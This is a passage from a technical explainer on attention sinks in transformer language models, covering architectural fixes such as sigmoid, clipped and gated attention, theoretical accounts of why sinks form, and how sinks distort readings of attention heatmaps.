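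These runs also indicate that massive activations serve to give a token a special key. The model with a learned token before the text had massive activations at that token, which has to pass through the ordinary layers to get its key. Models with a learned key stored directly in each head had none, because those layers don't have to produce that key.

### Attention that doesn't have to sum to 1

A more radical change is to drop the softmax. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

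$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

With sigmoid attention, if every score is −5, every weight is about 0.007, so the head can attend to almost nothing. Because the weights no longer sum to 1, Gu and colleagues divided each by the row's total before computing the sink rate. The rate was 0.4% in the small model, which had a loss of 3.70. When they did the same division during training, so that the sigmoid weights summed to 1, the rate was 30%. The normalization therefore encourages sinks, rather than the exponential in the softmax.

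They repeated the comparison with 1 billion parameters. The softmax model had a sink rate of 45% and a loss of 3.07, while the sigmoid model had 2.5% and 3.10. The sigmoid model's perplexity was therefore about 3% higher. Sigmoid attention had been slightly better in the small models, so it's unclear whether it would fall further behind at larger sizes. The sigmoid model had no massive activations, and it was as stable as the softmax model during further training on conversations.

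Models that allow negative weights also had almost no sinks, even when a form of normalization limited the weights. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, which gives a head another way to add nothing. But these models had clearly worse losses, at 3.85 or above.

### Adding a term to the softmax

A smaller change keeps the softmax but adds 1 to its denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

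Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score after division by $\sqrt d$. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens and gives each a score of −5. The ordinary softmax would still give them 100% of the attention. With the extra 1, each gets about 0.7%, or about 2% in total. The 1 behaves like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value of zero, so this is the learned key from above with $k^*$ set to zero.

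According to the survey by Su and colleagues, *From Attention to Activation* found that this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. The activations' kurtosis, which measures how extreme their outliers are, fell from 1,657 to 3.1, close to the 3 of a normal distribution.

One weakness is that the 1 stays the same as the text grows. With 1,000 tokens that all score −5, the exponentials sum to 6.7, and the real tokens again get 87% of the attention. To bring that down to 2%, the head would have to lower every score to about −10.8. The gpt-oss models avoid this with a learned number in the softmax, called a sink logit, which replaces the 1 with a separate $b_h$ for each head. A positive $b_h = \exp(c_h)$ acts like a token that always scores $c_h$. In the example with 1,000 tokens, a $c_h$ of 5.8 would bring the real tokens' share down to 2%. Unlike the learned key, however,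 a sink logit is the same for every query, so a head still has to change its scores for the real tokens to be idle at one position and active at another.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, instead clipped the attention weights after the softmax. They wanted to store BERT's activations as 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values. The largest activation in their BERT was 735, and covering a range that wide puts the values about 3 apart, so most ordinary activations round to zero. More than 97% of the unusually large activations occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. They traced these outliers to heads learning to leave token representations unchanged. The softmax can make a weight very small but never exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the attention scores before it further apart.

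Clipped softmax stretches each weight $p$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off what falls outside:

$$p' = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, (\zeta-\gamma)\,p + \gamma\right)\right)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs zero without needing a sink. Clipped weights also have no gradient, so training stops pushing their scores further.

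With these settings, BERT's largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and its perplexity on hidden words improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. Converting this model to 8 bits raised its perplexity only to 4.55, while the standard model's perplexity rose to over 1,000 on average after the same conversion.

### Gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues also proposed a gate, a small learned unit that can switch off a head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested over 30 versions of this idea on much larger models. In their best version, the gated output at position $i$ is

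$$o'_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_g$ is a learned matrix for the head and $x_i$ is the normalized residual stream at the position that attends. Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1. If an evenly spread row gives the output (0.7, 1.0) and both gate entries are 0.02, the head adds only (0.014, 0.02), and no token had to serve as a sink.

They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens. The table compares several gates:

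| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Average peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One for each output entry | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One for each head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
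| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row has the same learned matrix and responds to the same input, but it can't close, and the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate. Heads seem to lose the sink only when they have another way to produce a small output. A gate on the values can suppress a particular token's contribution, but it can't switch the head off for one query and leave it on for another. This gate removed most of the massive activations but only about a third of the attention to the first token.

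Nearly half of the perplexity gain doesn't depend on removing sinks, since the gate that can't close achieved it with the sink intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's nonlinearity, because without a nonlinearity between them, the value matrix and the output projection act as a single linear map.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on their 7-billion-parameter model. A gate for each head lowered the sink rate from 46% to 6%, a single gate for all heads at a position lowered it to 31%, and gates that depended only on the position lowered it to 41%. None of them changed perplexity much, so the improvement in the other study may depend on the model or its training.

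One gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model, and Qiu and colleagues report that it increased running time by less than 2%. But the gain shrinks with long training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved only from 6.18 to 6.13, and the MMLU score rose from 59.1% to 59.6%. The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, one model failed to train without the gate, but with it reached a better perplexity than at a lower rate.

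The two models differed most on very long texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, they scored almost the same on a long-context test at that length, 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. The researchers then stretched the models' rotary encoding to handle 128,000 tokens without further training, and at that length the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. They suggest that the stretching disturbs the sink the ordinary model relies on, but did not test this directly.

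These measurements cover only the first token, so they can't rule out sinks elsewhere. Fesser and colleagues counted sinks at every position in a vision transformer and found that gating removed no-op-like sinks, which fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, while broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Language models may respond differently, but a gated model whose attention heatmap has no stripe in the first column could still have sinks in other columns.

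### Use in released models

Su and colleagues report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, like gpt-oss, has a learned sink logit in each head, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. When MiniMax tried a learned softmax term, the first token remained the main sink in some heads, whereas in the small models a learned key replaced it completely. This may be partly because a constant logit, unlike a learned key, does not vary with the query.

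It is less clear how much these changes improve the released models. Qiu and colleagues measured the gate's benefits by comparing experimental models that were otherwise nearly identical, but Qwen3-Next differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Su and colleagues add that developers have to train a model from scratch to use either method, so existing Llama and Mistral models keep their sinks.

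## Theory and toy tasks that explain why sinks form

In the pretraining experiments, most first-token sinks disappeared once heads had another way to add nothing to the residual stream. Theory can help explain why an ordinary softmax head needs a sink to add nothing. Toy tasks let researchers watch a sink form in a model small enough to analyse in full.

### Why an average is rarely close to zero

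A head's output is an average of value vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The output can therefore be near zero only if the weighted value vectors cancel out, or if one value vector is close to zero and gets almost all the attention.

In the earlier example, "green" has the value (3, 1) and "tea" has (−1, 2). Their shortest weighted average has a length of 1.70, with 65% of the attention on "tea". Changing the queries and keys can't bring the length close to zero, because the second entry is at least 1 in both vectors and so in every average of them. If the head can also attend to a BOS token with the value (0.1, 0), it can reduce the length to about 0.1.

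A head can keep its output near zero in any text by attending mostly to a token with a tiny value vector. The value vectors of other tokens can sometimes cancel, but the attention weights needed for that depend on which words the text contains.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a proof. In the setup, a head must copy earlier tokens at some positions and output exactly zero at others, and the BOS value is assumed to be zero. If two conditions hold, only full attention to BOS can produce the zeros. The copying must use every direction of the head's input, so that the value matrix can't erase any of them, and the input vectors in each text must either be linearly independent or all lie on one side of a plane through zero.

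They report that these conditions hold in trained models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, every ordinary token they measured had a negative cosine with BOS, so all these vectors lie on one side of a plane, with BOS on the other. But the proof only rules out exact cancellation. The vectors can still have a short average if they lie close to the plane, and a small output may be enough for a real head.

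### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues designed a toy task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which a head is useful only at some positions. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. The three most common characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers, and the character after a trigger is always a copy of the one before it.

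One possible sequence is BOS, h, i, t, i, s, e, s. The table shows what a model has to do at each character and where a trained head attends:

| Current character | Next character | How to predict it | Head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | i | Character statistics | BOS |
| i | t | Character statistics | BOS |
| t (trigger) | i | Copy | i |
| i | s | Character statistics | BOS |
| s | e | Character statistics | BOS |
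| e (trigger) | s | Copy | s |

Guo and colleagues trained a model with one head and one feed-forward network on this task. The head learned the pattern in the table, and BOS had the shortest value vector. When they zeroed the head, predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, while the other predictions didn't change. When they zeroed the feed-forward network, the model could still copy fairly well but predicted the other characters almost at random. The head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia behaves similarly, but the toy head can switch between active and dormant from one character to the next.

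### How attention and value size reinforce each other

The toy model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Yet attention to BOS kept growing long afterwards, and the BOS value kept shrinking. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the feed-forward network already predicts the ordinary characters perfectly. Let $p$ be the correct probabilities for the next character, $u$ the attention score of BOS, $b$ its value, $n$ the number of other tokens and $\bar v$ their average value. If the other tokens all score 0, the model's prediction scores at a non-trigger character are

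$$\log p + \frac{e^{u}\, b + n\,\bar v}{e^{u} + n}$$

The first term is already right, so the head can only make the prediction worse, unless it adds the same amount to every character's score, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax.

Suppose first that $b$ is zero. The unwanted part is then $n\bar v/(e^u+n)$, which shrinks roughly like $e^{-u}$ as the BOS score grows. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of this error, so both the loss and its gradient shrink like $e^{-2u}$. Gradient descent therefore raises the score at a rate proportional to $e^{-2u}$, which gives

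$$u(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

after training time $t$, plus a term that stays bounded. Training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to the score and cuts the unwanted part to less than a third. The score keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

Suppose that $u$ is already large. The fraction is then almost equal to $b$, so any unevenness in the BOS value distorts the prediction at every non-trigger character, and training removes it. If $b$ starts out random, training leaves a vector whose 64 entries all equal the average entry of the original $b$, and this vector is typically about an eighth as long as the original.

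Guo and colleagues call this loop mutual reinforcement. When BOS has a small value vector, a head can attend to it with little effect on the head's output. The more attention BOS gets, the more its remaining value distorts that output, so training shrinks the value further.

Their theorem doesn't show that a sink has to form, because the loss is also at its minimum with a low BOS score if the BOS value exactly cancels the other tokens' contribution. They report that trained models still end up with a high score. The theorem assumes that every text contains the same number of each character, which probably explains the difference. When the counts vary, a fixed BOS value can't cancel the other tokens' contribution in every text, but a high BOS score keeps the remainder small.

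The cancelling solution may still leave a trace, because at any finite score the best BOS value points partly against the values of the other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found slight opposition of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changing the attention function and the optimizer

If the softmax drives this loop, removing it should stop the sink from forming. Guo and colleagues replaced it with ReLU attention, in which negative scores become zero and the weights don't have to sum to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, but the BOS score didn't grow and the BOS value didn't shrink. Sigmoid attention had a similar effect in language models with up to a billion parameters.

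In toy models with at least three layers, the residual stream vector at BOS also became extremely long, as it does with massive activations. This depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The vector's length grew steadily under Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the steps, the sink still formed but the huge vectors did not. Similarly, the 7-billion-parameter models kept their sinks after a change in normalization shrank their massive activations.

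### How well the toy task predicts OLMo

Guo and colleagues compared the toy task with the published checkpoints of OLMo-7B:

| Pattern during training | Theory | Toy models | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink's score grows with the logarithm of time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Sink's value shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sink's residual stream grows steadily | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| All ordinary queries give the sink nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

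Even in the toy model, the logarithmic growth was only approximate. It lasted from about step 1,000 to step 10,000. The score then rose faster and levelled off around step 100,000. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but the model used Adam, so some mismatch is unsurprising.

For the last row, they added one of 128 random tokens to the end of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24 of OLMo, the scores these tokens gave to the two sinks varied much less than the scores they gave to other words. The toy theory predicts this, but so does any account in which queries share a component that points towards the sink's key. The test also used only one short text and one layer, which is limited evidence for a claim about training in general.

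Matching curves can't establish that attention to the sink and the shrinking of its value reinforce each other. Gu and colleagues' small models provide better evidence that a small value attracts attention, since heads attended to an extra key when its fixed value vector was short but not when it was long. Testing whether attention also shrinks the value would require keeping attention to the sink low during training and checking whether its value still shrinks.

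### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task that no softmax model of a certain kind can solve without a sink. Sinks may therefore form because a task requires them, not merely because they are easy to learn.

Every input consists of BOS, one trigger token and some ordinary tokens. Three entries of each token's vector mark its type, and the remaining entries hold random content, except in BOS, which has no content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. The model is scored by its largest error at any position on any input.

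Write $j$ for the position of the trigger and $a_{i1}$ for the attention that position $i$ gives to BOS. The theorem says that for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that every single-layer softmax model with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left(a_{i1} \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ for all } i \ne j\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

In other words, as the model approaches a perfect solution, almost all attention at every non-trigger position must go to BOS.

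The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the head often gives some ordinary token $x$ a sizeable weight at positions where it should output zero. In a text containing only BOS and $x$, that weight would be at least as large, because adding tokens can only lower the softmax weights of those already there. The output at $x$ in this short text must be near zero. BOS contributes almost nothing to it, because the model must also output zero at the first position, where BOS attends only to itself. The value of $x$ must therefore also be close to zero. A similar argument covers positions that attend to earlier tokens.

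This must be true of more than one token, because the head often gives ordinary tokens such weights. Among the tokens whose values must be close to zero, two, $z$ and $z'$, differ clearly in one content entry and match in all others. If each is placed between BOS and the same trigger, the correct outputs differ by $(z-z')/2$. But because the values of both tokens are close to zero, the model's outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's own value. When there are at least two content entries, $z$ and $z'$ can be chosen to differ in an entry that doesn't lie along this direction, so the model must get one of the two texts wrong.

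A head can't use a word as a sink and also copy it later. This may explain why sinks tend to form at BOS, separators and full stops. A head rarely has to copy anything from these tokens, so it loses little if their values are close to zero.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem requires only that the weights in each row sum to at least some fixed positive number and that adding a token never raises an existing weight. It therefore doesn't apply to the softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator, whose weights can sum to nearly zero. Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU attention model that solves the task perfectly and gives BOS no attention at non-trigger positions.

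With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. The models in this proof are also stacks of attention layers without the feed-forward networks and residual connections of real transformers.

Ran-Milo trained models on sequences of 16 tokens to test the predictions. The single-layer softmax model gave BOS nearly all its attention at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test inputs. The ReLU model was about as accurate, with BOS attention near zero. Larger models, which did have residual connections, followed the same pattern. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink while others did, which is consistent with the theorem.

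Súkeník and colleagues criticize Ran-Milo's proof for assuming that a pair of tokens can be moved from anywhere in a text to positions 2 and 3 without changing the vectors the head receives. In a real model, a word's vector usually depends on its position and on the words before it. The proof by Súkeník and colleagues accounts for position, and they report that Ran-Milo's main theorem follows from a more general version of it.

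A more basic limit is that the task requires an output of exactly zero. Language modelling may not often require this, since Gu and colleagues' small models predicted text well with few sinks.

### Switching a head off by attending to itself

A head can also stop moving information between positions if each token attends only to itself, which gives a dark diagonal in the heatmap. The output at each position is then the token's value, a fixed linear function of that token's vector. The head still transforms each token, much like part of a feed-forward network. Súkeník and colleagues call this a soft switch, and they call an output of zero a hard switch.

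Diagonal heads don't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, because a token that attends to itself and has an ordinary value doesn't produce a zero output. But they show that a model can keep tokens separate without a sink. Using a threshold of 40% of a head's attention, Súkeník and colleagues found diagonal patterns in 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, that 0.6% makes up over a tenth of the heads without a sink.

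They suggest that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights, so weight decay penalizes them less. For the query and key matrices together, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values of their product. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens after BOS, all with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let $\kappa$ be the score a token needs in order to win nearly all the attention. A sink needs a product matrix with one singular value, while a diagonal pattern needs one for every token:

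$$\text{sink: } \kappa\sqrt{T+1} \qquad\qquad \text{diagonal: } \kappa\,(T+1)$$

For 255 tokens after BOS, the sink requires $16\kappa$ and the diagonal pattern requires $256\kappa$. The sink requires less because every query can share one direction, whereas the diagonal pattern must distinguish each token from all the others.

A sink can also require larger weights, because if a token benefits from the update it gets by attending to itself, the feed-forward network has to produce that update instead. Súkeník and colleagues trained single transformer blocks on the copying part of Bigram-Backcopy and compared the total size of their weights. For texts of more than 100 tokens, the total for the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to text length, while the total for the sink solution hardly grew. Their theory assumes a separate vector for each position, and they haven't fully extended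 it to the rotary encoding that Llama uses.

The pretraining results only partly support this explanation. Stronger weight decay increased the sink rate up to a point, but most sinks formed even without weight decay, so it can't be the main cause.

Súkeník and colleagues also looked for heads in real models that resemble the one in Bigram-Backcopy. In 16% of GPT-2's heads, 13% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 21% of Gemma 7B's, the sink and the previous token together received at least 60% of the attention, and each received at least 10%. These shares don't show whether the heads switch between copying and resting, as in the toy task, or split their attention between the two tokens at every position.

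### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues emphasize the whole model rather than the single head, and argue that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and repeating it can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and eventually turn into a single colour. The problem, called over-smoothing, is well known in graph neural networks, which update each point in a graph using its neighbours.

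They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input changes the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. For each layer, define the connection from token $k$ to token $j$ as

$$\bar a_{jk} = \sum_{h} a_{jk}^{h} + \delta_{jk}$$

where the sum runs over the heads and $\delta_{jk}$, which is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, stands for the residual stream. The bound is then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a_{j,k_{L-1}}^{(L)} \cdots \bar a_{k_2,k_1}^{(2)}\, \bar a_{k_1,i}^{(1)}$$

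Here $C$ depends on the size of the weights. A change can travel from $i$ to $j$ along many paths, taking one step per layer. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its connections, and the bound adds up the strengths of all the paths.

In a two-layer model with one head per layer and $C = 1$, given the sequence BOS, "green", "tea", a change to "green" can reach "tea" in either layer. If attention is spread evenly, the bound on the change's effect on "tea" is 0.94. If "green" and "tea" each put 0.9 of their attention on BOS and divide the rest evenly, the bound is 0.11. Attention to BOS can't pass the change on, because BOS can't attend to later tokens. This makes the first position a particularly good sink for limiting mixing, whatever its value vector is.

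The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word also changes the queries and keys that determine them. It is only an upper limit, so the real sensitivity could be low even without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues take their measure of sensitivity from research on over-squashing, a different problem in which too much information has to fit into one vector. Lee explains that low sensitivity is the warning sign there, because it means a distant input no longer has any influence. Barbero and colleagues instead treat high sensitivity as the danger. A sink that protects a token from irrelevant changes also makes it harder for relevant changes to reach that token, so a head benefits from the sink only if it can attend to other tokens when needed.

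### The perturbation test in Gemma 7B

To test the idea in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest writer" to "best writer", which keeps the number of tokens the same. They compared the two versions at every position and layer. The effect of the change stayed fairly contained with BOS in front. Without BOS, the change affected other tokens' vectors much more, and attention in the four heads they plotted became much smoother.

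In a second test, they asked the model to add longer and longer lists of numbers. The tokens' final vectors were more alike without BOS than with it, and this effect grew with prompt length.

These results show that BOS limits mixing in the trained Gemma model, but they are weaker evidence that training produced the sink for this purpose. Removing a token that holds most of the attention forces the other weights up, so we would expect more mixing whatever the reason for the sink. Models that always have BOS first in training can also break down without it, and this breakdown could cause part of the extra mixing.

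Súkeník and colleagues tested a premise of the argument, that more evenly spread attention makes tokens more alike. They proved that spreading attention can instead keep tokens further apart than self-attention would, if a head's value and output matrices reverse the differences between tokens strongly enough. They found few such heads in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, and about half of the heads met a condition under which spreading attention always increases similarity. When they made Llama's attention weights even, the tokens became considerably more similar. The premise therefore usually holds in practice.

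### Whether the two explanations compete

Doing nothing and preventing over-mixing are largely the same behaviour, seen in one head or across the whole model. When a head puts most of its attention on BOS at one position, it adds almost nothing there. When hundreds of heads do this across dozens of layers, information spreads more slowly through the model. Barbero and colleagues connect the two ideas using a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest. They call this behaviour an approximate no-op and a real case of Bigram-Backcopy.

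The two explanations differ on whether the sink's value vector must be short. A no-op requires a short one, but the sensitivity bound holds even if it is long, because the BOS value can't carry a change from one word to another. The short values in most language models therefore favour the no-op explanation. Over-mixing alone also can't explain why models mostly use sinks rather than a diagonal pattern, where each token attends only to itself, because both prevent mixing between tokens.

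The toy tasks also show that sinks can form without a risk of over-mixing. Ran-Milo's single-layer model takes only 16 tokens and mixes them once, yet it gives BOS nearly all its attention at non-trigger positions because the task requires a zero output there. In a deep model, training could strengthen the sinks further because they also slow mixing.

Comparing models of different sizes doesn't settle how much this benefit matters. Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models, and the sink rate rises from the smallest Llama 3.1 to the largest. But the largest also has 126 layers instead of 32 and nearly 16 times as many heads. With more heads, each may be more specialized and therefore inactive at more positions, so the no-op explanation also predicts this rise.

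### The short-range explanation

Sun and colleagues, who traced the massive activations in Llama-style models, think sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby tokens. They observed that heads with sinks give most of their remaining attention to tokens close to the query.

A sink can't favour nearby words directly, though. It takes the same proportion of attention from every other token, so the ratio between near and distant words stays the same. Its effect depends on whether the head has found a match. Suppose a matching nearby word would score 13, the sink scores 10 and 1,000 other words score 0:

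| Situation | Matching word | Sink | Other words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, with sink | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Match, no sink | 99.8% | – | 0.2% |
| No match, with sink | – | 96% | 4% |
| No match, no sink | – | – | 100% |

When a nearby word matches, the head can ignore distant words with or without a sink. The sink matters when nothing nearby is relevant, because all the attention would otherwise go to irrelevant words. The short-range explanation is therefore a special case of the no-op explanation, for heads whose relevant words are nearby.

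Sun and colleagues also describe the sink as a gate that the model has learned, since most first-token sinks disappear when each head has a gate that responds to the current input. This result fits the over-mixing explanation equally well, because a closed gate also stops information from spreading.

The over-mixing and short-range explanations differ most clearly on whether long or short contexts make sinks useful, and some pretraining results support each. The no-op explanation doesn't depend on either, because a head can have nothing to contribute in a text of any length, as the 16-token models show.

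## How sinks mislead readers of heatmaps, and how to correct the reading

A sink can hold most of a head's attention weight while adding little to the head's output. Readers usually assume that a heatmap's dark cells mark the words a head uses, so sinks often mislead them. Sinks also make the rest of the plot harder to read and distort many of the summaries researchers calculate from attention weights.

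### Treating the darkest column as the most important word

The simplest mistake is to conclude that a model relies on [SEP] or BOS because its heads attend to it. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) trained BERT on five classification tasks and recorded the final layer's attention from [CLS], the token whose vector the classifier reads. In four of the tasks, [SEP] was among the two kinds of token that received the most attention. Yet a separator is unlikely to matter more than nearly all the words for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

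Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared attention weights with a direct measure of each token's importance. They trained a six-layer model without a causal mask to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. For example, after "the key to the cabinets", the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". To measure importance, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention from [CLS] was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. Attention in the higher layers was nearly uniform, so weights can be a poor guide to importance even without a strong sink.

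To test whether a sink contributes anything, setting its value vector to zero while keeping its key is better than deleting the token, because the model may collapse without BOS even if BOS contributed nothing.

### Faint cells and the colour scale

Plotting software often gives the darkest colour to the largest number in the plot, and Kobayashi and colleagues scaled their heatmaps this way. If the largest weight is 0.95, on BOS, a word with a weight of 0.07 gets about 7% of the full colour and looks almost white. Clark and colleagues show attention weights as lines of varying darkness in one figure, and warn in the caption that some are too low to see.

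A token can matter even if its cell is hard to see. In the earlier example, "drinks" had a weight of 0.07 and a value vector of length 5, so it contributed twice as much as BOS. Bricken and Pehlevan, who found such tokens in GPT-2, say they can "skip the line".

Capping the colour scale at 0.2 would make "drinks" visible, but it would do the same for words with the same weight and tiny value vectors. Plotting each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector separates the two cases. If one head's largest contribution in this plot is 0.05 and another's is 5, separate colour scales make them look equally strong, so it is safer to use one scale for all the heads in a layer.

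### Averaging over heads

Many plots average the heads in a layer to save space. Suppose a layer has 12 heads. Eleven are idle, with 0.90 of their attention on BOS and 0.02 on a verb, while the twelfth puts 0.90 on the verb and 0.05 on BOS. The average is 0.83 for BOS and 0.09 for the verb, which looks much like a layer in which all 12 heads are idle.

If the BOS value has length 0.2 in every head and the verb's has length 5, the summed lengths of their contributions are 2.0 for BOS and 5.6 for the verb. Contributions from different heads can also cancel, so it is better to add the vectors first and then measure the length of the sum:

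$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

The problem grows as more heads put most of their attention on a sink. Barbero and colleagues report that BOS gets almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B. At that level, a heatmap averaged over all the heads would give each of the other tokens in a 1,000-token prompt about 0.02% on average.

### Word alignment in a translation model

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much an analysis can improve when it uses vector lengths as well as attention weights. They trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to work out which German word corresponds to each English word. Heads in the model's English half can attend to the whole German sentence, including a special token at its end.

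For each English word, they chose the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution. They combined all the heads in a layer and compared the resulting word pairs with a human-made reference. The alignment error rate is 0 if the pairs match the reference perfectly.

One complication is that the model reads one English word while predicting the next. When it has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", heads in the early layers attend to "ein", and those in the later layers attend to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored the alignments in both ways. The table gives the error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs:

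| Heads per layer | English word to match | Chosen by weight | Chosen by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The one just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 | The one predicted next | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 8 | The one just read | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 8 | The one predicted next | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Two standard word alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 on the same data. With four heads, choosing by weight gives a slightly higher error rate than either program, while choosing by contribution gives one between the two.

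Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token, which gets large weights but has a short value vector. If an English word attended most to this token, they assumed the word had no German counterpart, so the sink removed links from the alignment. In one example sentence, switching to contributions corrected two wrong alignments.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the sink alone, because value vectors also differ in length between ordinary words. Excluding the end-of-sentence token and then choosing by attention weight would be a useful comparison. Kobayashi and colleagues note that earlier studies had probably excluded this token.

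Going from four heads to eight raised the error rate from 29.8 to 38.7 with selection by weight, but only from 25.0 to 26.3 with selection by contribution. One suggested explanation is that the larger model has more heads that don't capture alignment. The larger rise with selection by weight would be expected if extra resting heads add weight to the sink, though the 38.7 is uncertain because its standard deviation between training runs was 8.9.

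The size of the contributions also helped identify useful heads, but only for one of the two relations. In the four-head model, the layer with the largest average contributions was the best for matching the word just read, with an error rate of 25.0. For the word predicted next, the layer chosen this way had an error rate of 83.0. Large contributions indicate that a head or layer is active, but not what it does.

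### Hiding the sink and rescaling

A common fix is to delete the sink's column from the plot and rescale each row so that the remaining weights sum to 1. This makes the other cells visible, but it hides whether the head was inactive.

Take two heads that attend to BOS, "green" and "tea". The first has the weights (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the second (0.10, 0.72, 0.18). After removing BOS and rescaling, both rows become (0.8, 0.2). With the values used before, (3, 1) for "green", (−1, 2) for "tea" and zero for BOS, the heads behave very differently:

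| Row | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First head, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.22, 0.12) | 0.25 |
| Second head, (0.10, 0.72, 0.18) | (1.98, 1.08) | 2.26 |
| Rescaled row, (0.8, 0.2) | (2.20, 1.20) | 2.51 |

The first head is nearly off, and the second adds a vector nine times as long as the first head's. The rescaled row is close to what the second head does, but it exaggerates the first head's output tenfold. It matches what the first head would do if someone deleted BOS from the cache, which may never happen when the model runs.

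Hiding the sink can be harmless when the reader only wants to know which word gets the most attention. Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they tested BERT's heads for syntax, and took the most-attended remaining word as each head's prediction. They report that excluding the two tokens made little difference to most heads' accuracy. Rescaling the remaining weights can't affect such a test either, because it doesn't change their order.

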